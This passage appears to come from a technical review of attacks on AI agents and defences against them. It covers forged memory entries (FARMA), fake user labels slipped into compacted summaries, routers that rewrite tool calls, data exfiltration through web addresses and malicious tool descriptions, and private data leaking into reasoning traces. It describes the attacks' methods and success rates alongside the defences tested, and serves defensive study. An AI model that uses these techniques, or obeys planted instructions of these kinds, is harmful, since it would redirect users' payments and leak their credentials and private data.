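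Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, a separate check on what the agent saves and retrieves. Before the agent saves an entry, a language model scores it for harm, source, contradictions and other properties, and fixed rules turn the scores into a decision. When the agent retrieves entries, a second check drops any that contain instructions or unverifiable claims from outsiders. In its strictest form, AM-Sentry cut the average attack success rate below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. None of the attackers knew about the defence, so attacks adapted to it may succeed more often.

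The results of this kind of check depend on the model that does the scoring. The January re-examination included a defence that gave each new entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them malicious, and gave them all perfect scores, so a later filter based on those scores would not have removed any of the malicious ones.

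### A record of a check that never happened

The memory entry about the supplier's new account saves the bookkeeper's firm a second phone call. If an attacker forged that entry, the agent would also skip the call, without being told to. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) introduced an attack of this kind, called FARMA. It resembles the attacks that misled agents with forged reasoning in web pages, but it places the forgery in the agent's record of its own past decisions.

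The attacker first plants three entries, written in the style of the agent's decision log, stating that earlier software has already completed the check. The attacker then adds ten more that cite the previous ones as precedent. The repetition makes the agent more likely to retrieve the forged entries. It also defeats defences that look for entries inconsistent with the rest, because the forged entries outnumber the genuine ones.

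FARMA requires far more access than an attacker gets by sending an email. The attacker must be able to write to the memory repeatedly and mark each entry as the agent's own verified work. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that a compromised plugin, a shared store or an insider could provide this access. They also cite MINJA as proof that an ordinary user can cause harmful writes, but it isn't clear that such a user could control how the agent labels them. FARMA's success rates therefore apply only if the attacker can already write and label entries in this way.

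The researchers counted a success only if the agent behaved safely with an empty memory and unsafely after the attack. In 50 trials per condition, the attack always succeeded against an agent that imports medical records, whether it ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52% of the time against an agent that answers questions and 48% against a shopping agent. Those two agents had search results or product listings that could contradict the forged history, while the medical agent had no comparable information. Given how much six genuine entries weakened MINJA, the 100% rate might also be lower if the medical agent's memory already held real records of the same check.

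Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence, SENTINEL, which examines entries before the agent stores or uses them. Four simple layers check for suspicious words and declared sources. The fifth, which did all the work against FARMA, combines five signals of forgery into a score:

F = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

Each signal s is between 0 and 1, and each weight w is 0.2. The signals include a mismatch between an entry's source and its style, claims about more past runs than the store contains, and implausibly perfect records. SENTINEL rejects an entry if F exceeds 0.5. It cut FARMA's success rate to zero on the medical and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent, and rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But the researchers acknowledge that it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the signals and reworded the forgeries.

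*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) confirmed this weakness and proposed a defence that ignores the wording. When the agent wants to skip a safety check because its memory says the check is complete, the software looks in a separate log of the actions it has carried out. If the log contains a matching check for the same patient, purchase or other subject, the agent may skip the new one. Otherwise the software performs the check.

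Only the trusted software that carries out actions can write to this log. Each entry i records an action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ and the step number sᵢ, and ends with a code:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short check value from a message and a secret key. Each log entry's check value depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain, and nobody without the key can repair it. Checking a log of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for one call to GPT-4o-mini.

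Rahman and Kim compared this defence (PoEM) with their own reproduction of SENTINEL and several alternatives. The table shows the results on GPT-4o-mini, averaged over three agents modelled on those in the FARMA study. A skip is legitimate if the check had actually taken place.

| Defence | Original forgeries that succeed | Reworded forgeries that succeed | Legitimate skips blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
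| None | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 33% |
| Detector of unusual entries | 78% | 85% | 0% |
| Signature from an authorised writer | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Always perform the check | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signatures don't stop forged entries because the attacker writes them through a plugin that has write permission, so they carry valid signatures. A valid signature identifies the writer without establishing that the entry is true.

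Writing style partly explains why SENTINEL's two false-alarm rates, none of 326 and 33%, differ. Rahman and Kim wrote the genuine entries in three styles, and SENTINEL rejected the third of entries that deliberately used the formal language of an audit log. In a separate test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, it blocked 50% of legitimate skips. SENTINEL might raise few false alarms for an agent that never writes in this style, but many for a company that wants clear audit records.

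PoEM's own rates follow almost directly from its design. If the software blocks every skip that the log does not support, a forged memory cannot cause one, even if it misleads the model. The experiments mainly confirm that the program works as intended, and the three models tested were already old.

The harder problem is deciding what to put in the log. PoEM checks only the decisions that its developers connect to it, so a false memory can still lead to other harmful actions. Once a check is logged, the agent can skip it indefinitely, even if the underlying data has changed, unless someone adds an expiry date. The protection fails if an attacker gets the key or can make the trusted software record an action. In the bookkeeper's case, a person makes the phone call, so the log would contain no proof of the call unless the firm had a trusted way to enter it. PoEM also cannot check a remembered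 fact, such as an account number.

Rahman and Kim argue that the threat grows as models improve, citing success rates for reworded forgeries of 98% on GPT-4o and 44% on Llama 3.1 8B. But their comparison covers only three models, two from the same family, which is too few to establish a trend.

### Notes, skills and compacted summaries

An agent's working files can carry false information even if the agent has no dedicated memory system. In one setup, Pulipaka and colleagues stored the agent's memories in a text file in its workspace. With related requests, the whole attack succeeded 56–68% of the time on four models and 3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates were close to those for retrieved memories. The skills that HERMES saves are also working files. Dash and colleagues warn that HERMES revises its skills after using them and treats any step that ran without an error as sound,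 so a harmful step could become more firmly embedded over time.

Compaction, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a summary, creates a working file that no person wrote and few people read. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (October 2026) found that some agents lose track of who said what during this process. Five of the nine open-source agents studied combine the conversation into one string before summarising it, with a plain-text label before each message to show whether it came from the user or a tool. If a web page contains an imitation of the user's label, the text after it looks like a message from the user. The summary then lists that text among the user's instructions, and the agent reads it as the user's own words when it resumes work.

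The attack can work even when the summarising model follows its instructions. The model is meant to record what the user asked for, and it does so accurately from a corrupted transcript. Even if it is instructed to ignore commands in the conversation, it may still record the forged line as one of the user's requests.

Dabirsiaghi planted a false statement that the user had already approved certain commands. The five agents that combine messages (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) recorded the statement in their summaries as the user's instruction 87–100% of the time. The rate was zero in Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue, which keep each message's role in a separate field that text cannot alter. Codex's and Continue's summaries often included the planted text, but as something the agent had read in a document.

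This attack also succeeds only if the agent acts on what it remembers. In short test conversations, agents ran the attacker's command nearly every time. When the context was full, as it is when real agents compact, the false approval still reached the summary every time, but agents ran the command in only about 20–40% of trials. The rate was about 50% in a live test of pi, in which the agent read a malicious setup guide over the network, and zero when the same guide lacked the forged line.

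Most of these tests used the agents' real summary prompts with made-up conversations and a simple test agent that ran commands without asking for approval. A sandbox or a person approving commands would stop some of these attacks, but pi has neither by default. The same method could also steer an agent's plan away from a file that the attacker declared off limits, so an agent reviewing code might miss a hidden weakness without running any suspicious command.

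An outside attacker can reach these agents through a troubleshooting page or the documentation of a software package that the project uses. An attacker on the team could use the project's own onboarding guide. Package documentation appeals to attackers because security tools scan a package's code but not its written instructions.

Dabirsiaghi's defence checks every instruction that the summary attributes to the user against the user's original messages, which the software still has, and relabels any that don't match. This caught 77% of the false approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content, while a warning in the summary prompt stopped only 13–25% of the false approvals. Dabirsiaghi also recommends escaping imitation labels before combining the messages. This may protect less than it seems to, because escaped delimiters often still misled GPT-5.2 in tests by Choi and colleagues.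 Keeping each role in a separate field has a better record, with no successful attacks in four agents. It is a simple way of tracking where data came from, which several of the stronger isolation designs also do.

### False memories in commercial assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their successful attacks on the companies' own websites. The assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results confirm that the attacks work outside the laboratory, but they are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed there, because the researchers chose ones that had already succeeded. In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resisted most of the attacks aimed at actions.

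SpAIware, an earlier attack on ChatGPT, also used planted text to write to the assistant's memory. According to Karamchandani and colleagues, OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw.

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that businesses were planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories. The results from *Hidden in Memory* suggest that this kind of entry is a good choice for an attacker. Commercial claims were among the easiest for the researchers to get into memory. Once in the context, invented product preferences affected 41.5% of answers on average across six models, more than false political beliefs or personal details did. That average includes unrelated requests, which false memories rarely affected, so the rate would be higher for someone asking what to buy.

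## What can a service between the agent and the model read and change?

A router carries the model's answers back to the agent and can alter them on the way, so it can change what the agent does even when the model answers correctly. Planted emails, forged tool results and false memories, by contrast, all work by misleading the model.

People use routers, also called relays or gateways, to reach many models through one account, pay less, switch automatically when a provider fails, or get models that are hard to buy in their region. Adding a router can take a single change to an agent's settings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, examined 25 agents and chat programs popular on the router OpenRouter and found that 23 let users supply their own key or send requests to an address of their choice.

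### Two encrypted connections

Encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, and the router is one of those ends:

1. The agent's software encrypts its request and sends it to the router, because the user has entered the router's address in the settings.
2. The router decrypts the request and chooses a provider.
3. The router opens a second encrypted connection and sends the request to the provider.
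4. The response comes back the same way, so the router also decrypts it before passing it on.

The router therefore receives the system prompt, the documents, the tool calls and any passwords in them as plain text, without breaking any encryption. Only material that the provider has encrypted separately, such as reasoning blocks, stays hidden. Routers can also form chains. For example, a reseller may buy access from an aggregator that uses OpenRouter. All three can read and change this plain text, but the user sees only the reseller.

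Suppose the bookkeeper's agent uses a router. The model correctly calls the payment tool with the supplier's name, the account ending in 4471, the amount of £2,340 and the reference 1182. The router replaces the account number. The call still names a real tool and has all four fields in the right format, so the agent's software accepts it and pays the wrong account.

Luo and colleagues write the model's response as r = (x, c), where x is the text that people read and c is the tool call. The router delivers a different call, c′. The attack succeeds if c′ has a different effect from c while everything the user can inspect looks much the same. The agent's software checks that c′ is valid in form, but it cannot check whether the model wrote it.

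Training a model to resist prompt injection does not stop a router from altering the model's responses. On a set of simulated agent tasks, altered responses redirected agents running on five models in 89.1% of cases, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. Luo and colleagues note that the two rates are not directly comparable, because an injection works only if the model follows it, whereas a router changes the response itself.

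### What 428 routers did

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first large measurement of this problem.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an analysis of the full study, describes how the researchers bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for suspicious activity. They also let the routers see decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet.

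| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a decoy cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. A short test would have missed both conditional attackers. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent ran commands without asking for approval in a project that used one of two programming languages.

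About 2% of the routers injected code, but the sample doesn't represent routers in general. Most came from Chinese-language markets and communities, most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates, and the study excluded routers that companies run for their own staff. Only one of the 28 paid routers was bad, which is too few to tell whether paying makes a user safer. Even within the sample, the counts are probably too low, since other routers may attack only under conditions that the tests never met. The tests also couldn't detect a router that copied a credential without using it.

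*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 other services in October 2026, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found no confirmed injection in 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions. This is consistent with the April study, because if 2.1% of routers inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none that do about 65% of the time (0.979²⁰). The services also took credit cards or PayPal and had English websites, and the tests included no secrets or long sessions that might have triggered an attack.

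Four of the services returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them. They returned 30 such calls, 24 of them from one service. None did so in a second round of tests. The researchers could not tell whether the services had added the calls or the models had ignored the setting. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did for an identical request. Either hidden instructions added by the service or false token counts could explain the surplus.

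### Leaked keys, weak relays and LiteLLM

An honest router can expose its users if it sends their traffic through a dishonest or insecure one. Liu and colleagues tested this with two decoys. The first was one of their own OpenAI keys, which they leaked in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven Codex sessions.

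The researchers then set up poorly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and router operators or others soon used them to carry real traffic. About 2 billion tokens passed through, along with 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions, whose users had probably never heard of the relays. The researchers could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions, and in 401 (91%) the agent would have run them without asking for approval.

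An attacker can also take over the router's software. LiteLLM is an open-source router that many companies run themselves. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions on 24 March 2026, which were available for about 40 minutes before the package index PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes code that stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers. Customers who ran the official packaged image were not affected.

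Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the LiteLLM compromise to dependency confusion, in which software installs an attacker's package in place of the intended one. LiteLLM, which is better placed to know, believes the compromise came through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. The incident is evidence of how much a compromised router can expose, but the known harm came from the malicious package, not from altered tool calls.

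Running a router in-house removes the outside operator but doesn't eliminate the risk of attack. In August 2026, LiteLLM disclosed and fixed a flaw that let any authenticated user make the router send its provider keys to a server the user chose.

### Do agents carry out the altered calls?

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in July how Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode handle a malicious router's output. They recorded the model's responses during ordinary work on three real programming problems, then replayed them with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing harmful software. Some versions simply replaced the response, while others included an explanation that made the call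 look routine.

None of the four agents blocked any of the calls, even the crudely disguised ones. More restrictive settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a call that the model did not write. Automatic review also failed, because the review requests went through the same router. Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the results apply to agents working without supervision.

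Users might not notice the attack from the results. Claude Code's completion rate on programming tasks fell by less than one percentage point with two of the models tested and by about seven points with the other two. These figures come from only three tasks, and Fu and colleagues ran each combination of task and malicious call once.

In May, Luo and colleagues studied a subtler harm, in which the altered code still works but has a security weakness. In 60 trials on real bugs in the web framework Django, the code failed a hidden security check 69% of the time with tampering and 10.5% without. It passed the project's ordinary tests 52% of the time with tampering and 58% without. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the ordinary tests had the weakness, which mostly confirms that the router worked as designed. The small drop in ordinary test results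 matters more, because developers often rely on those tests to decide whether to accept an agent's work.

### Ways to limit a router's power

The simplest remedy is to connect directly to the provider. For people who need a router, researchers have tested five others.

| Remedy | Effect on tampering | Hides secrets from the router? | Reported cost | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
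| Policy checks by the agent's software | Prevents calls that break a rule | No | Blocks some harmless calls | The router, for every call the rules allow |
| Anomaly screening | Detects some altered calls | No | 6.7% false alarms | The router, for calls that look normal |
| Append-only log | Only records it | No | About 1.26 KB per entry | The router, while the agent works |
| Responses signed by the provider | Detects altered tool calls in time to block them | Not without added encryption | About 3 ms per call | The provider and the checking software |
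| Router in attested hardware | Prevents it | Yes, except for sizes, timing and similar details | About 6 ms per small request | The hardware, the reviewed code and the provider |

A policy check compares each tool call with fixed rules before the call runs. Liu and colleagues tested one that allowed commands to download only from approved sites and install only approved packages. It blocked every malicious call in their main test and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. But an attacker who knew the rules and kept within them got past it every time.

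A similar list blocked only 31–44% of malicious calls in tests by Fu and colleagues, and 30–44% of the calls it blocked were harmless. Their tests included bugs and thefts that involved no unapproved site or package, whereas the first test consisted of calls that the rules were designed to catch. They also had a separate language model review each call, over a direct connection that the router could not alter. The reviewer blocked 39–64% of malicious calls, depending on which model was used and how the calls were disguised.

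Narrow rules may work better for narrow tasks. If the bookkeeper's payment software accepted only account numbers from a list the firm keeps elsewhere, the router could not send the money to a new account. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend that the agent's software reject calls to any tool the user has disabled, rather than rely on the router to pass on the restriction.

Anomaly screening gives each call a score for suspicious features. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it flagged 89% of plain injections but only about half of those that substituted a package or waited for a trigger. If only one call in 1,000 were malicious, the screen would raise about 75 false alarms for every plain injection it caught. With the false-alarm rate lowered to 1%, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and missed nearly all the substituted packages. The test data were artificial, so the rates could differ in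 practice.

An append-only log helps a company find out after an incident which sessions and credentials passed through a bad router. It has to be stored where the router cannot reach it. The log contains the response the agent received, not the one the model wrote, so it cannot prove on its own that anyone changed a call.

### Signatures from the provider

A digital signature would let the agent's software check where a tool call came from. Luo and colleagues built such a system, in which a gateway beside the model signs

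b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, s identifies the session, t the turn, q the request and c the tool call. The function κ puts the data in a standard form, so that harmless changes to spacing or field order don't matter, and H computes a short digest. Software on the user's computer recalculates b from what it sent and received, and runs the call only if the signature matches. Changing the account number in the bookkeeper's payment would change H(κ(c)). Changing the invoice before the model read it would change H(κ(q)), and replaying an old response would give the wrong s or t.

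A router could try to remove the signature, so the checking software has to know in advance that the provider signs its responses. It also has to get the provider's public key through a channel the router does not control. The router can still refuse to deliver a message, but the user would notice.

In the tests, the system rejected every altered response and none of the 694 genuine ones. The added delay was tiny compared with the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. But the researchers ran the signing gateway themselves and did not test routers that convert responses from one provider's format to another's, which many routers do. The signature also does not cover ordinary text, so a router could still change what the agent tells the bookkeeper.

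No major provider appears to sign tool calls in a way that users can check. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues reported in November that signatures were unavailable through the services they tested. OpenAI and Anthropic protect reasoning blocks with cryptography, but their own servers check the blocks, so the user's software can't use this protection to verify a tool call.

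A 2026 proposal at the IETF, an internet standards body, would have providers sign their responses and publicly declare that they do, so that a missing signature would be detectable. The signature would cover the exact bytes of a response. Luo and colleagues found that with signatures of this kind, genuine responses fail verification when a router makes harmless formatting changes, so the proposal might need something like κ to work with existing routers.

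### Routers that cannot read the traffic

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. It handles plain text only inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. The user's software checks the enclave before sending anything:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's code and records a fingerprint of the finished program in a public log.
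2. The user, or a coding agent working for them, reviews the code, builds the program and saves its fingerprint.
3. At the start of a session, the hardware signs a statement (an attestation) that gives the fingerprint of the program now running and ties it to the encrypted connection.
4. The user's software sends the request only if the fingerprints match.
5. The program passes the request and response along unchanged, and only to providers on a built-in list.

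The operator still chooses accounts and handles billing, but sees only encrypted messages and usage figures. In the paper's tests, attacks that rewrote calls, substituted packages, waited for triggers or stole secrets all worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The enclave accounted for about 2 of the 5.7 milliseconds that AEGIS added to a small request. Large requests took longer, with a median delay of 183 milliseconds at 4 megabytes.

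An attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is safe, so someone has to review the code. To make that review practical, Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles unencrypted text to 851 lines. When they planted ten flaws in a small test version, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The design also depends on the enclave's hardware being secure, and it does not hide the size or timing of messages.

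AEGIS does not convert between providers' formats, so it lacks some of the convenience of a router. Operators must also choose to install it, and an operator who profits from stolen credentials has no reason to. Xie and colleagues suggest that organisations could refuse to use any router that fails the check, which would at least give honest operators a reason to adopt AEGIS.

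## What do tool calls, reasoning traces and stored logs give away?

An agent can expose private data even when nobody intercepts its traffic, because it passes data to other parties as part of its ordinary work. Tool providers read the calls they receive, the company that runs the model reads the reasoning trace, and IT staff or an outside monitoring company may read the logs. When the bookkeeper's agent pays the paper supplier, the payment provider needs the account number, but it doesn't need the firm's payment policy or the rest of the inbox.

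### Private data in web addresses

A tool's provider sees only what the model puts in a call, so an attacker who wants more data has to get the model to send it. The model might put more in a tool's fields than the task requires, make a call the task doesn't need, or open a web address with private data added to the end. Opening such an address leaks the data because the site owner's server receives the added text and can save it.

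EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is the best-known case in a real product. An outsider could send an email containing instructions, which Copilot followed when it later retrieved the email to answer a question. Copilot wrote private data into an image's address, and the user's browser sent the data out by loading the image, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers.

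*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured how often an agent sends data out through web requests. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a secret key in its context. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the software fetched a preview of the page, as many assistants do, and added it to the context. An attacker controlled the page and had planted an instruction to send the key to another server.

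The researchers put the instruction in four parts of the page. They also varied whether the link was direct or went through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the attack, so checking only the answer would have missed nearly all of them. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when it was meant to send the key whole, and in 185 of 240 (77%) when it was meant to send it in pieces. The 77% counts any contact with the server, so the attacker may have received the complete key less often. Splitting the key made the attack less reliable, but a filter that looks for complete keys can miss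 a four-character fragment.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the high rates partly reflect a set-up that favoured the attacker. The key was in plain view, the system prompt contained little except the format for tool calls, and the model was small. They suggest that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only the small one. Choi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since planted instructions almost never worked against their GPT-5.2 agents.

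Lan and colleagues also tried several defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs each. Without a defence, the agent contacted the attacker's server every time. A warning in the system prompt lowered the rate to 67%. Tags marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference on their own, but the warning and tags together lowered the rate to 57%.

A software-enforced list of permitted domains blocked every request, which was almost guaranteed because the attacker's domain was not on the list. An attacker could get around such a list by taking over a permitted site or finding one that redirects visitors elsewhere. The list also stops the agent from opening any unlisted site, which matters little for an agent that pays invoices but would make a research assistant nearly useless.

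Two filters that inspected the contents of requests also reduced successful attacks to zero, but this result is hard to interpret. The agent tried to contact the attacker in only 23% of runs with one filter and 0% with the other. A filter that acts on a finished request should not affect what the model attempts, so something else may have changed between the tests.

### Tools that collect too much

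An attacker can also publish a tool and wait for people to install it, but the tool receives only what the model passes to it. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore studied how a tool's name and description can get an agent both to choose the tool and to copy its own context into the tool's inputs. They trained a language model to write such descriptions by rewarding it when a simulated agent did both. The descriptions make the extra information seem necessary for the tool to work properly, without giving obvious orders.

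Agents running on Qwen3 8B, the model used in training, chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the attacker wanted the user's request, 89% for the conversation history and 86% for the list of installed tools. The attacker then received the request almost word for word, along with most of the history and about 65% of the tool names. The attack also worked on six other models, including GPT-5.1, which chose the tool 56–85% of the time.

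Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases and then passed on text close to the original conversation. One possible reason for the lower rate, among several, is that Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, while the simulated users in training had only three to five genuine ones. A tool that collects about one conversation in five could still be worth publishing to an attacker.

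In this attack, the malicious tool is usually the first and only one the agent calls, so it doesn't receive other tools' results. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that the agent calls last. The user has installed the attacker's tools alongside a genuine service such as GitHub or PayPal. In a tool description, the attacker claims that the agent must record each completed task with a logging tool, which the attacker also runs. The agent then sends that tool the user's request, the name of the other service, that service's response and its own answer. If the bookkeeper had installed a currency converter with such a description, the converter's owner would receive the payment provider's confirmation, even though the payment involved no foreign currency.

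Hu and colleagues tested four models with five services on 555 tasks. In 18 of the 20 model-service combinations, the agent could use the genuine service, and it made the extra call 63–100% of the time. On average, 77–96% of the fields in those calls were accurate. In the other two combinations, GPT-5 wrote its tool calls in an invalid format, so its 0% score doesn't mean it resisted the attack.

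Users would often have received the result they expected. The share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations. Both exceptions involved GPT-5, whose completion rate under attack fell from 72% to 51% on the GitHub tasks and from 51% to 33% on the tasks with the map service Mapbox. The researchers also reproduced the attack in two commercial products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not measure how often it works there.

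These tools are hard to detect from their descriptions, because genuine descriptions also include instructions on when and how an agent should use the tool. In the logging study, one detector flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also 136 of 159 genuine ones. Another flagged none of the malicious descriptions. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors, including a scanner designed for the Model Context Protocol, and these missed 97–100% of the malicious tools.

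Three other defences also did little to stop the logging attack. On GPT-4o with GitHub, it succeeded 63% of the time with no defence and 55–60% with each of the three. One of them, IPIGuard, limits the agent to tool calls planned in advance. It may have failed because the malicious description was already in the context when the agent made its plan.

Jia and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Two of them chose the malicious tool 6–10% of the time, compared with 34–67% for the original model. Their inputs to ordinary tools scored 2.83 and 2.57 out of 10 for quality, down from 3.55 for the original. But the original model chose the right ordinary tool only 18% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how much such training would harm a capable model's performance.

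Hu and colleagues propose checking each call when the agent makes it, for example by requiring separate approval to send data from one service to another, but they did not test this. As Jia and colleagues point out, tools often legitimately need context, so a strict check on inputs would also block useful calls. A translation tool, for instance, needs the text it is translating.

### What a tool call could leak and what models do leak

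A tool call that can carry private data doesn't always do so. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, published in March 2026, measured the two separately. For each attempt j, they define U_j as the private items that the system retrieves and uses, and V_j as the items that an attacker can recover from something visible. They then count two outcomes:

- Some leakage: V_j contains at least one item.
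- Complete leakage: U_j ⊆ V_j, meaning that the attacker recovers every item the system used.

The attacker in this study is a user who asks questions meant to draw out private items. The researchers first replaced the model with a fixed program and confirmed that items could leak through both the inputs and the results of tool calls. They then tested five models, with 150 attempts per condition, and repeated the test with questions that set the same task without asking for the private items. The table gives the share of attempts with some leakage.

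| Model | Tool inputs, attack | Tool inputs, no request for private items | Tool results, attack | Tool results, no request for private items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28% | 3% | 37% | 7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 27% | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 31% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% | 100% | 2% |

The system's design determines what can leak, and the question and the model largely determine how much does. DeepSeek leaked something every time it was attacked and nothing otherwise. The low rates without an attack are only partly reassuring, because the store held just five items and an agent with access to a full inbox has many more opportunities to include something by accident.

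The attacks also often leaked only part of the data. GPT-4o leaked at least one item through tool inputs in 99% of attacks, but all of them in only 49%. In document search tests, the five models leaked something in 80–98% of attacks and everything in at most 21%. Agents with a memory did worst, revealing every retrieved entry in every attack.

Software that searches for exact copies of private items will miss some leaks. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs themselves and found private information in 100. In 12 of those, the model had reworded the information, so exact matching found nothing.

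### Private data in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can contain private data even when the answer and the tool calls don't. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave early evidence of this in *Leaky Thoughts*. They wrote 20 fictional user profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions, and 8 situations, such as booking a restaurant. For each of the 4,160 combinations, a model had to decide whether to share one detail. They told the model to use placeholders in its reasoning, such as "<name>" instead of the person's name.

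The eight open reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. Private data appeared in 19–78% of their traces, depending on the model, while placeholders appeared in at most about 5%. The researchers examined 100 traces with leaks, and in about three quarters of the leaks the model simply recalled the private detail. For example, when asked whether to share the user's age, a model would begin by writing down the age.

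When Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the answers' privacy score rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data also rose, by about 12 points. The models also became less willing to share details that the situation called for.

Otroshi Shahreza found the same problem in newer open models in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (November 2026). Each model acted as an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or a tax office. Its system prompt contained three fictional people's records and a rule against telling the logged-in user anything about the other two. The user then made 630 requests in six languages, for example asking for another person's social security number or giving a wrong number for the model to correct.

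The table shows the share of complete replies in which a protected record appeared. The last column shows results for the same test with an added instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning.

| Model | Only in the reasoning | In the answer | In either | Only in the reasoning, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 7% | 79% | 87% | 5% |
| Apertus 70B | 20% | 51% | 73% | Not tested |
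| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 42% | 65% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 13% | 75% | 89% | 17% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 49% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first column ranges from 3% to 49%, but a low figure does not mean that a model is safe. Apertus 8B scored only 7% because it usually put the record in its answer as well. Judged only by its answers, Olmo 3.1 32B would rank among the best of the eight models, yet half of its replies exposed a record. The added instruction did not significantly reduce leaks in any model.

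The rates also depend on the question. When the user asked for only a yes or a no, for example on whether someone had a particular diagnosis, 36–87% of replies contained the record only in the reasoning. Olmo 3 7B sometimes copied other people's records when the question was unrelated to them, including in 32% of its replies to a question about a form's deadline.

Neither study tested the leading closed models, whose makers withhold the full trace. It's therefore unknown how often private data appears in the reasoning of the agents that most companies buy.

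### Why hiding the trace is not enough

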